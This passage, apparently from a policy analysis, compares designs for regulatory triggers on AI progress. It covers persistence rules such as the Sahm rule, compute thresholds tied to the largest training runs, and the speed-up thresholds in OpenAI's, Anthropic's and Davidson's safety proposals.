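That should have settled the question of size, but officials still had to decide whether the service was legally a search engine. The Commission was still assessing this in April 2026, when the average had reached about 159 million, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). It designated ChatGPT on 31 August, with compliance due by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months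 to September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

The averaging and the half-yearly reports therefore explain only part of the delay. Another ten months passed between the October figure and the designation, and compliance takes four more. Much of that time was spent on a question of definition, which a shorter averaging window would not have answered. A trend trigger for AI could face similar delays if nobody had agreed in advance which models count as comparable, or who decides when a reading is valid.

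### The Sahm rule

Economists have a similar problem with recessions, which are hard to recognize in their first months. Claudia Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2026) compares the average US unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average from the previous 12 months. If the latest average is at least 0.5 percentage points higher, the indicator signals the start of a recession.

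If the lowest average was 4.0%, for instance, the signal comes when the latest average reaches 4.5%. If the other two months were at 4.0%, a single month would have to reach 5.5% to trigger it. A one-month jump that large is unlikely, but a steady rise can trigger the signal within a few months.

The rule gave a signal in the summer of 2024, after unemployment rose to 4.3%, but the economy kept growing and no recession followed. A common explanation is that immigration had enlarged the workforce, so unemployment rose largely because more people were looking for work, and less because of layoffs. Sahm had warned that her rule was an empirical regularity and "not a law of nature" (quoted in the Wikipedia article *Sahm rule*).

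A longer average might not have prevented this false alarm, because the rise in unemployment was real and lasted for months, but had a different cause from the one the rule was built to detect. A trend trigger for AI could raise a similar false alarm if scores rise for several quarters because developers are training for the tests. Identifying the cause of a lasting change requires other evidence.

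The rule also has a rolling baseline, so a reading of zero shows only that unemployment is no higher than its recent low. The indicator fell from 0.35 in December 2025 to 0.13 in April 2026, and Sahm's later readings were close to zero over the summer. If unemployment rose sharply and then stayed high, the indicator would also return to zero after a year or so. A rolling baseline is fine for detecting the start of a recession, but it would be a poor test for deciding when an emergency is over.

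AI regulators could directly copy the Sahm rule's treatment of revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the unemployment data once a year, which can change recent readings, so Sahm also publishes a version, *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, that uses only the data available in each month. With a similar record of AI scores, a company could check whether a trigger fired on the figures published at the time, even if Epoch AI later re-estimated them.

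### Setting the length of the window

Window lengths from these fields do not transfer directly to AI, where the quantities being measured can grow much faster. The US unemployment rate usually changes by a fraction of a percentage point over three months. The DSA threshold was set at about 10% of the EU's population, which has grown by 2.7 million since 2020. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months, a period that might satisfy OpenAI's policy that a speed-up must last "several months". It grows 23-fold over the 18-month window that the researcher Tom Davidson has proposed, and 512-fold over the three years used in the Digital Markets Act.

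Measuring the window in doublings, or in comparable model releases, therefore makes more sense than copying a number of months. But a shorter doubling time does not make the readings more reliable. If the evidence takes six months to arrive, the regulator must accept either six months of growth or more false alarms.

The three rules also use different windows because they have different consequences. Sahm designed hers to send stimulus payments automatically. A false alarm would give households some money they didn't need, while a late alarm would leave families without help as a recession deepened, so a short window is better. The Digital Markets Act restricts how a company can run its business and targets lasting market power, so there is a better case for a window of years. The DSA's extra duties, mainly risk assessments, audits and data sharing, fall somewhere in between.

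The trade-off can be made explicit. Let P be the probability that the change is real, W the cost of waiting another quarter if it is, and F the cost of acting if it is not. As a rough rule, the regulator should act once

P × W > (1 − P) × F

P depends on how likely a change was before anyone took a reading. If that probability is π, a real change puts each reading above the line with probability q, and an error does so with probability p, then after k independent readings above the line

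P = πq^k / (πq^k + (1 − π)p^k)

With π = 0.1 (an invented figure) and the earlier values of q = 0.8 and p = 0.1, P is 47% after one reading above the line, 88% after two and 98% after three. Real changes are so rare with these values that a single reading above the line is more likely to be a false alarm than a real change, even though only one reading in ten is wrong when nothing has changed.

The right number of readings then depends on the ratio of W, the harm from waiting a quarter, to F, the harm from acting by mistake. If W is twice F, one reading is enough. If they are equal, the regulator should wait for two readings, and if F is ten times W, for three. Nobody knows W or F with any precision for a pause in AI development. F would include lost revenue and delayed benefits from AI, and companies might be less willing to accept a second pause after a needless first one. W probably rises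 as models become more capable, which is a reason to wait for fewer readings later on.

Correlated readings change the answer more than moderate errors in the costs do. If one wrong reading makes the next wrong 70% of the time, while readings after a real change remain independent, three in a row bring P only to 54%. After waiting six months, the regulator is hardly more certain than after the first reading. It would be better in that case to use the time to run a different kind of test or find out whether other developers have achieved the same speed-up.

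Responses that do little harm if the change turns out not to be real can start sooner. One reading could be enough to require developers to report more often or let outside experts check their figures. Stopping work across the industry would normally require more evidence, but a pause that expired after a month unless new evidence supported it would have a lower F than an open-ended one, and could reasonably begin on weaker evidence.

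## Compute thresholds that move with the largest training runs

A level trigger avoids the delays of a persistence rule because it can fire as soon as one model crosses the threshold. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Few models had reached 10^25 FLOP when the EU chose that figure, or 10^26 when California did, and developers have kept training larger ones. One proposed solution is a frontier-connected threshold, which is based on the largest training run to date. It rises automatically as the largest runs grow, but one unusually large run can move it.

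### Why fixed thresholds drift

A fixed compute threshold falls further below the largest training runs as those runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP used about half as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but only a fiftieth as much as Grok 4.

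At the same time, models at the threshold become more capable, because developers learn to get more out of the same compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives estimates of this gain from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which compound to about 6-fold to 150-fold over three years. A model trained on 10^25 FLOP in 2028 could therefore be as capable as a 2025 model trained on 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

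A threshold meant to keep the number of models manageable for regulators should rise with the frontier, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should stay where it is or even fall. The best argument for no longer covering older capabilities is that governments and companies have had time to prepare for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible developers at the frontier can help others work out safety practices and defenses before a capability spreads. That is plausible for some risks, but the defenses may not be ready in time.

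### How many models a fixed threshold will catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They get this rate by averaging a published forecast of 3.4-fold growth, weighted at three quarters, with the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023, weighted at one quarter. They assume that developers will use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

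Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In their data on 296 notable models, models that each used at most a fraction m of the largest model's training compute together accounted for roughly m^k of the year's total, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models below a tenth of the largest run share 10% of the compute, and models within one order of magnitude of it share the other 90%. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

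The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. The forecast includes 10^26 because of a US export-control framework that the Trump administration has since dropped, but California uses the same threshold. The number of new models passing 10^25 each year also grows in the median forecast, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

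The simulated intervals contain all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning set some of the simulation's parameters using data from the same years. Their database also misses many smaller models. When they shift compute toward smaller models to allow for this, the median count for the 10^25 threshold rises as high as 359.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that were probably below that threshold but that Epoch could not rule out. Kumar and Manning's median estimates were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so Epoch's count fits well between them. The two sets of figures are not independent, though, because Kumar and Manning used Epoch's data.

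Epoch AI forecast a faster rise in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, with about 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 a year later, compared with Kumar and Manning's medians of 24 and 47. It expected more than 200 by 2030, with alternative scenarios ranging from about 60 to more than 500. Epoch counts a base model and its later variants as one model, so a law that treated them as separate models would cover more. Under both forecasts, a regulator with a fixed threshold would need much more staff within a few years.

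### How a frontier-connected threshold works

Under the alternative that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator notes the size of the largest existing model every three months. Extra reporting or transparency requirements then apply to any model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth of that size. They forecast that this rule would cover a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35.

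Holding the reference model constant for three months gives developers a little certainty, but not enough. A new record can't change the rule mid-period, but Epoch AI estimates that recent frontier training runs last about 100 days, so a developer could start a run while one threshold applies and finish it after another has taken effect.

The steady count also depends on how concentrated the compute is. Kumar and Manning consider a year in which developers use 10^30 FLOP for training. If the largest run takes 5%, the rest is enough for about 56 average-sized models within an order of magnitude of that run. If the largest run takes 50%, the rest is enough for about five.

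In Kumar and Manning's data, one image-recognition model, ResNet-101, used about 78% of the compute in 2018. By the same arithmetic, that leaves room for about four models. Kumar and Manning excluded 2018 as an outlier when they chose the range for the largest run's share, and they removed DeepMind's AlphaGo systems for the same reason. These exclusions make sense for predicting an ordinary year, but a regulator can learn very little from the resulting forecast of 14 to 16 models about the year after an extraordinary run.

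Epoch AI's figures are another reason to doubt that the count will stay steady. Epoch found a median of only three models a year since 2010 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and its scenarios for 2030 range from three to 56. Kumar and Manning counted between 7 and 19 such models a year from 2020 to 2023, and the difference is probably due in part to the longer period Epoch covered.

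### What one very large run does to the line

With Grok 4 as the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the rule covers that model because it is larger than the old record. But at the start of the next period, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rule stops covering new models between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

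If one company finished training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP the week before the change and another finished an identical model the week after, only the first would have to report on its model. The second model would be no safer, and neither company would have done anything to earn an exemption.

This could exempt most of the industry. Suppose the five leading developers' largest runs were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP (only the first figure is real), and the leader trained the new model. The other four could all repeat their largest runs without any duties under the rule.

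The gap eventually closes, because at fivefold annual growth the leader would have reached 5 × 10^27 in about 17 months without the jump, and the threshold would then have risen to 5 × 10^26. The second-largest developer, starting from 4 × 10^26, takes about 19 months to reach 5 × 10^27. The rule therefore misses the most models in the first few months, when the regulator also knows least about whether the jump will last.

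DeepMind's Go-playing systems would have distorted the threshold for longer. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used roughly as much compute as the biggest of those systems had in 2017, so the threshold would have stayed almost flat for three years at a level set by a board-game program. At a minimum, a threshold tied to the largest training runs should count only general-purpose models.

### Four ways to steady the line

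A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the second-largest developer's run, to the median run among the leading developers, or to a fitted trend line. It could also keep following the largest run but limit each rise in the threshold. The table uses the five invented developers and sets the threshold at a tenth of the reference value in every case.

| What the threshold follows | Before the 5 × 10^27 run | Next period |
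|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Largest run of the second-largest developer | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Median of the five developers' largest runs | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Trend line fitted with the new run | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Trend line fitted without it | 5 × 10^25 | About 7 × 10^25 |
| Largest run, with rises capped at 50% a quarter | 5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |

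Tying the threshold to the second-largest developer protects well against a single jump. Even if the smallest of the five had trained the giant model, the threshold would have risen only to 5 × 10^25, because the former leader would have become second. The rule has to rank developers instead of models, because otherwise one company could take the top two places by training two giant models. The rule fails if two developers make the jump together.

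The median is harder to move. Three of the five developers would have to train models of around 5 × 10^27 FLOP before it rose tenfold. But the regulator has to decide which companies belong in the group, and replacing a company that trains large models with one that trains much smaller models lowers the threshold. A rule could also use rank directly, as Epoch AI does when it defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at their release. One giant run would then raise the cutoff only from the tenth-largest model to the one that was previously ninth-largest.

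How steady a trend line is depends on how it is fitted. If the regulator fits a least-squares line to five yearly records and the last is an order of magnitude above the trend, the end of the line rises by a factor of four. With ten yearly records, it rises by a factor of 2.2. The fitted slope also gets steeper, from fivefold to about eightfold annual growth with five records, so the error keeps growing until later runs correct it. The regulator can avoid this error by excluding the outlying run, but then it needs a rule for when to include it, which is the persistence problem again. A trend line can also keep rising after developers have stopped training larger models.

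A cap of 50% a quarter allows roughly fivefold growth a year. In the example, the threshold would take six quarterly steps to reach 5 × 10^26, by which time ordinary runs would have almost caught up with the giant one. The cap therefore keeps the threshold close to the old trend. If the whole field speeds up, the threshold lags behind and the rule covers more models than the regulator intended. This means some extra work for companies and regulators, but new models are still checked.

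A fixed floor is a value below which the threshold cannot fall. It matters when a median or second-place figure would otherwise set the threshold low enough to bring small companies under the rule. It makes no difference in this example, because every value in the table is above 10^25.

Every design with a moving threshold needs reliable figures for other companies' training runs, and few companies publish them. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if they should be accurate to within a factor of three, "likely" for a factor of ten and "speculative" for a factor of thirty. If the regulator overestimates the largest run by a factor of ten, the threshold rises as much as it would after a real tenfold jump. A median is less sensitive to one bad estimate, but a regulator would still want developers to report their compute confidentially.

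Even with all of these repairs, a moving threshold eventually stops covering models of a given size. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier. A moving threshold is reasonable for general reporting because it concentrates limited staff on the newest models. It is much harder to defend for safeguards against a specific danger, since another company's larger model doesn't remove that danger.

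### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Moving thresholds work best if the most capable new models also use the most compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models.

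Epoch AI attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages, called post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more worthwhile. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something.

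OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, which came out the same month. The table uses an invented figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and Epoch's estimates for the other models. Each moving threshold is a tenth of its reference value at the start of the quarter in which the model came out. The trend line starts at GPT-4's compute in March 2023 and rises fivefold a year.

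| Design | Threshold for GPT-4.5 | Threshold for GPT-5 | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | Both |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | Neither |
| Largest run | 5 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 only |
| Second-largest developer | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Both |
| Median of five developers | 3.8 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 | Both |
| Trend line | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 only |
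| Largest run, capped at 50% a quarter, with a floor of 10^25 | 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | Both |

Under the basic frontier-connected rule, Grok-3 would have raised the threshold ninefold between the two releases, and GPT-5 would have fallen below it despite being one of the most capable models in the world. The trend line does even worse, because it assumes that large runs keep growing at the old pace. Models from other companies would also have fallen below the threshold. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is less than 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the trend-line threshold for mid-2025.

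The exact results depend on uncertain estimates. In a later article, Epoch expects that training GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, which suggests that GPT-4.5 used well over 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold based on the second-largest developer's run would be 3 × 10^25 for GPT-5, the same as the invented figure for that model. A threshold based on the median would be 1.5 × 10^25, and GPT-5 would still be covered. GPT-4.5 would also exceed the fixed threshold of 10^26, and that one run would make OpenAI a frontier developer under a law like California's.

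On this evidence, a median with a floor of 10^25 FLOP looks like the best of the moving designs. Grok-3's jump doesn't raise it, and it covers GPT-5 on either estimate while excluding developers whose models fall below the EU threshold. But it would miss a model that reached the same ability with less than 10^25 FLOP, a problem no compute threshold can fix.

The drop in compute may be temporary. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It also notes that developers may use a large model to generate synthetic training data for a smaller one. If the regulator counts the compute used to generate that data, as the EU does, a successor that seems to have used less compute than its predecessor may have used as much or more.

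### How governments revise the legal thresholds

None of the current laws moves its compute threshold automatically. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update their thresholds and add other measures as the technology and the market change. The EU and California each have a procedure for doing so.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole text. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Kumar and Manning note that the threshold can move in either direction.

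This procedure is too slow for a threshold that changes every quarter. To change it that often, the Commission would have to put a formula into a single delegated act, and it is unclear whether its power to amend the threshold allows this. It could more easily raise the threshold once a year after reviewing the largest training runs, which would also let officials ignore an outlier.

Providers can argue that their model is an exception, which gives the EU some flexibility between revisions. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the argument should get easier to make for a model of a given size as the most advanced models improve. One outstanding new model could help every other provider make this argument. But unlike an automatic rule, this process leaves the burden of proof on the provider, and the Commission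 can reject the argument if the model is still dangerous.

If the Commission designated a model by its own decision, the provider can also ask it to reconsider. The provider has to wait at least six months and give new reasons.

SB 53 sets California's 10^26 threshold in statute, so only the legislature can change it. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and recommend updates. The Department has to favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can use to determine before training whether the law will apply to them. A number that the legislature revised every year or two would meet these criteria much better than a threshold based on a competitor's unpublished training run, which would do badly on all three.

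The main change in 2026 was that New York switched to a revenue test for large developers but kept its 10^26 threshold for frontier models. The EU threshold was still 10^25 in July.

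## Company thresholds for a lasting speed-up in AI progress

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for the pace of AI progress in their safety policies, mainly because they expect AI models to do more of the work of building better models. The policies are voluntary, and each company judges whether it has crossed its own threshold.

### OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on severe risks, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security.

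At the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is being a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

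Six months at four weeks a generation is about six generations in a row, so a single exceptional model could not meet this test. But "sustainably" could also mean that OpenAI could keep up the pace, even if it has not done so yet. On that reading, the company could declare the threshold crossed after one fast generation, based on a forecast.

A forum post from May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the speed test fires too late. It assumes that "several months" means six and that the pace jumps straight to five times normal and stays there. OpenAI would then make 2.5 years' worth of progress (the post rounds this up to three) before it had to stop. If the pace instead rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, it would average three times normal, and OpenAI would make another three years' worth of progress before the six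 months began. If the pace settled at four times normal, the speed test would never fire.

The post also objects that nobody can measure what the test requires. OpenAI does not define a generation, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or give a number for "several". To show how uncertain such measurements are, the post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly pre-training algorithms become more efficient, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That uncertainty is a good reason to want better definitions, but not a lower threshold such as the twofold one that the post cites from Anthropic's policy, because a doubling of the pace would be easier to miss than a fivefold increase.

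Another complaint is that OpenAI evaluates its own models. In the safety document for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside organization had evaluated. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor, but it would assess the effect on overall risk itself.

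The post proposes replacing the speed test with a trigger based on capability level. Development would halt when an independent body determined that a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tests had reached two months. That is about how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. This trigger would avoid the months of waiting, but METR could not apply it yet, because two months of full-time work is about 350 hours and its longest task takes 30 hours. One commenter on the post agreed that stopping immediately would be ideal but thought a line set in the future was more politically acceptable.

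AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* partly defends the High level for self-improvement, arguing that it is low enough because models below it are not frightening in this respect. OpenAI would therefore have to improve its security well before the pace reached five times normal, but the High level does not require it to slow down.

### OpenAI's planned replacement

Version 2 still appears to be the current framework, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been rewriting it since at least August 2026. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices at the end of September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Those practices include structured safety documentation for large training runs.

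What OpenAI did in August suggests how it might interpret its framework's requirement to halt. It had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, where the framework requires the same halt as for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Because the evidence was preliminary, the framework may not have required more. A finding on self-improvement could well lead to a similarly partial pause.

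At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These limits would be level triggers based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models account for much of the acceleration that Epoch AI found after 2024, so a trend trigger based on perplexity alone might have missed it.

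### How Anthropic doubled the pace on paper

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two parts, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" (Anthropic, 2026). Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result counts as much as doubling the compute.

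Anthropic set its threshold for dramatic acceleration at about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute within a year. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described this in words as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". If two years of progress equal 1,000-fold growth, one ordinary year equals the square root of that, or about 32-fold.

Readers noticed that the new wording could mean either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Automated research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Models can meet the threshold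 without a measured speed-up if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

The policy illustrates the doubling with a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years produce 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, which a company moving at double the pace would achieve in one year. Growing 18-fold in a year would not be enough because growth compounds. On a logarithmic scale, that is only 1.3 times the pace of 9-fold growth.

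Setting the threshold as a multiple of the normal pace also lets it adjust to the baseline. If ordinary growth were 9-fold a year, the old figure of 1,000-fold would require about 3.1 times the normal pace.

If compute keeps growing threefold a year, the doubling requires algorithms to improve 27-fold in a year to reach 81, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers would have to speed up even more because they need compute to test their ideas, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where she gives her own opinion. In her simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Tripling that pace with the same experimental compute would require researchers to work nine times as fast.

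In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4. If half of all progress comes from compute, as in Anthropic's example, the overall pace would rise by only about 20%. Anthropic described its clarification as minor because it had always meant the pace of progress, but a reader who took version 3.0 to mean researchers' productivity would have expected a much earlier trigger.

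### Which years count as normal

Anthropic changed the baseline again in version 3.4, effective July 2026. According to Cotra, the company now compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. This baseline has the advantage of being an observed rate. Under version 3.1, the company had to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI assistance.

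Choosing the fastest earlier period can make the threshold much harder to reach. On Epoch AI's index, doubling the pace from before April 2024 gives a threshold of 16.6 points a year, which the field had almost reached by 2025 without much automated research. Doubling the faster pace that followed gives 31. (Anthropic uses its own version of the index, so these figures only illustrate the size of the difference.)

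The older wording can be stricter in another way. Suppose that extra compute multiplies a company's pace by 1.4 and AI assistance multiplies it by 1.43, which together double it. Read literally, version 3.1 measures the speed-up against the pace the company would have reached without AI. That is 1.4 times its former pace, so the speed-up is only 1.43. Against a historical baseline, the company has doubled its pace, and the remaining question is whether AI accounts for enough of the increase.

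Neither wording includes a minimum duration, judging by the text of version 3.1 and Cotra's account of 3.4. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling without waiting for a year of results, which shortens the detection delay but makes the decision depend more on forecasting.

The consequences are milder than at OpenAI, so a weaker standard of evidence may be acceptable. Version 3.1 commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, logging and analysis of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic can still choose to pause.

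The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. One level applies when a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another covers models that can fully automate the work of a Google AI research team at a comparable cost. The first level doesn't specify a numerical factor, baseline years or a minimum duration, so the company has a lot of freedom in deciding whether a speed-up counts.

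### Davidson's two windows

In March 2025, Tom Davidson proposed a more precise rule in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025). He presents it as a rough research note and invites criticism. He is most concerned about AI that could triple the pace of software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data, prompting and tools, without any increase in compute. If a company previously halved the compute it needed for a given capability every 12 months, such an AI would let it do so every four months, so after a year it would need only an eighth as much.

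Davidson wants companies to act before that, when the pace of software progress has doubled. They would measure it every two months and look for three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–2023 pace, within 18 months. For the company in his example, that is an eightfold reduction in the compute needed. The speed-up must also plausibly be due to AI. If AI is very likely the cause, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months.

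A company that saw three years' worth of progress in 18 months would pause at least while it investigated the cause and whether the pace was likely to slow again. If AI was plausibly responsible, the pause would continue until protective measures were in place. The most important measures would be security good enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, safeguards against an AI tampering with the development of its successors, and approval of high-stakes decisions by a responsible third party. Companies would also set a speed limit for their own progress, with an exception for a company falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

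These windows respond faster to larger speed-ups. If the pace of progress suddenly becomes m times normal, a window of w months contains twice the normal progress after w/(m − 1) months. The table compares results from this formula with OpenAI's speed test. It assumes that "several months" means six and that both rules measure the same kind of progress.

| New pace | Davidson, 18-month window | Davidson, 6-month window | OpenAI |
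|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 18 months | 6 months | Never |
| 3 times normal | 9 months | 3 months | Never |
| 5 times normal | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 months |

Measuring only every two months could add up to two months to Davidson's figures. At five times the normal pace, his longer window still triggers at about the same time as OpenAI's test. The two differ most at two or three times the normal pace, where OpenAI's speed test does not trigger.

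In every row, the longer-window rule triggers when the company is 18 months ahead of its old trend, and the shorter-window rule when it is six months ahead. A single new algorithm worth that many months of progress could trigger either rule, even if the pace returned to normal the next day. Davidson chose the longer window partly to avoid flukes, and it does filter out small ones, but only the investigation during the pause can show whether a large gain is a one-off jump.

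He shortens the window because a company doesn't need to worry about luck if it knows that AI caused the speed-up. That is mostly right, but a speed-up caused by AI still might not last. An AI might find one exceptional improvement and then nothing comparable for a year.

Both windows could also be too slow to catch a sudden change, so Davidson adds a test of what new models can do, such as ten AI research tasks that they must complete without help. A company might argue that a model unable to complete five of them could not speed up research much. Any AI that could triple the pace of progress must be very unlikely to fail the test, so early versions could be easy. If a model passes but the company doubts that it will make much difference, the company pauses development while a few employees try the model in a controlled experiment. If the company then decides to continue, it reviews the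 decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would trigger another pause.

The next table compares Davidson's rule with the two company policies that give numbers.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (Critical) | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Time between model generations | Overall AI capabilities | Software progress |
| Baseline | 2024 | Expected pace without significant AI contributions | 2020–2023 |
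| Speed-up | 5 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Duration | "Several months" | None stated | 18 months, or 6 if AI is very likely the cause |
| Cause | The model itself | Plausibly automated research | Plausibly or very likely AI |
| Alternative test | Superhuman research scientist | Could replace all research staff | Set of AI research tasks |
| Response | Halt until safeguards are specified | Security, monitoring and reporting | Pause unless protections are in place |

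### Why the cause matters

An attribution test counts a speed-up only if a named cause explains it. Anthropic's version excludes speed-ups caused by growth in staff, compute or general productivity. Without such a rule, one huge training run could meet the double-rate test. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms normally contribute a factor of three each. If a company trained a model with 27 times the previous year's compute and its algorithms improved only threefold, effective compute would grow 81-fold, enough to meet the test even though the company had not learned to do research any faster. Davidson avoids this problem by measuring software progress separately, so a larger run doesn't count.

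Anthropic's other reason is that automated research can compound, because better models help researchers produce still better ones. A doubled pace may therefore soon double again. Buying chips and hiring people don't compound in this way, and both are limited by money, supply and talent. Davidson adds that competition between companies is less dangerous when progress depends on compute, because companies have to wait for new chips and can roughly estimate how many their competitors own. If software alone could drive very fast progress, a company would find it much harder to rule out that a competitor was quickly pulling ahead.

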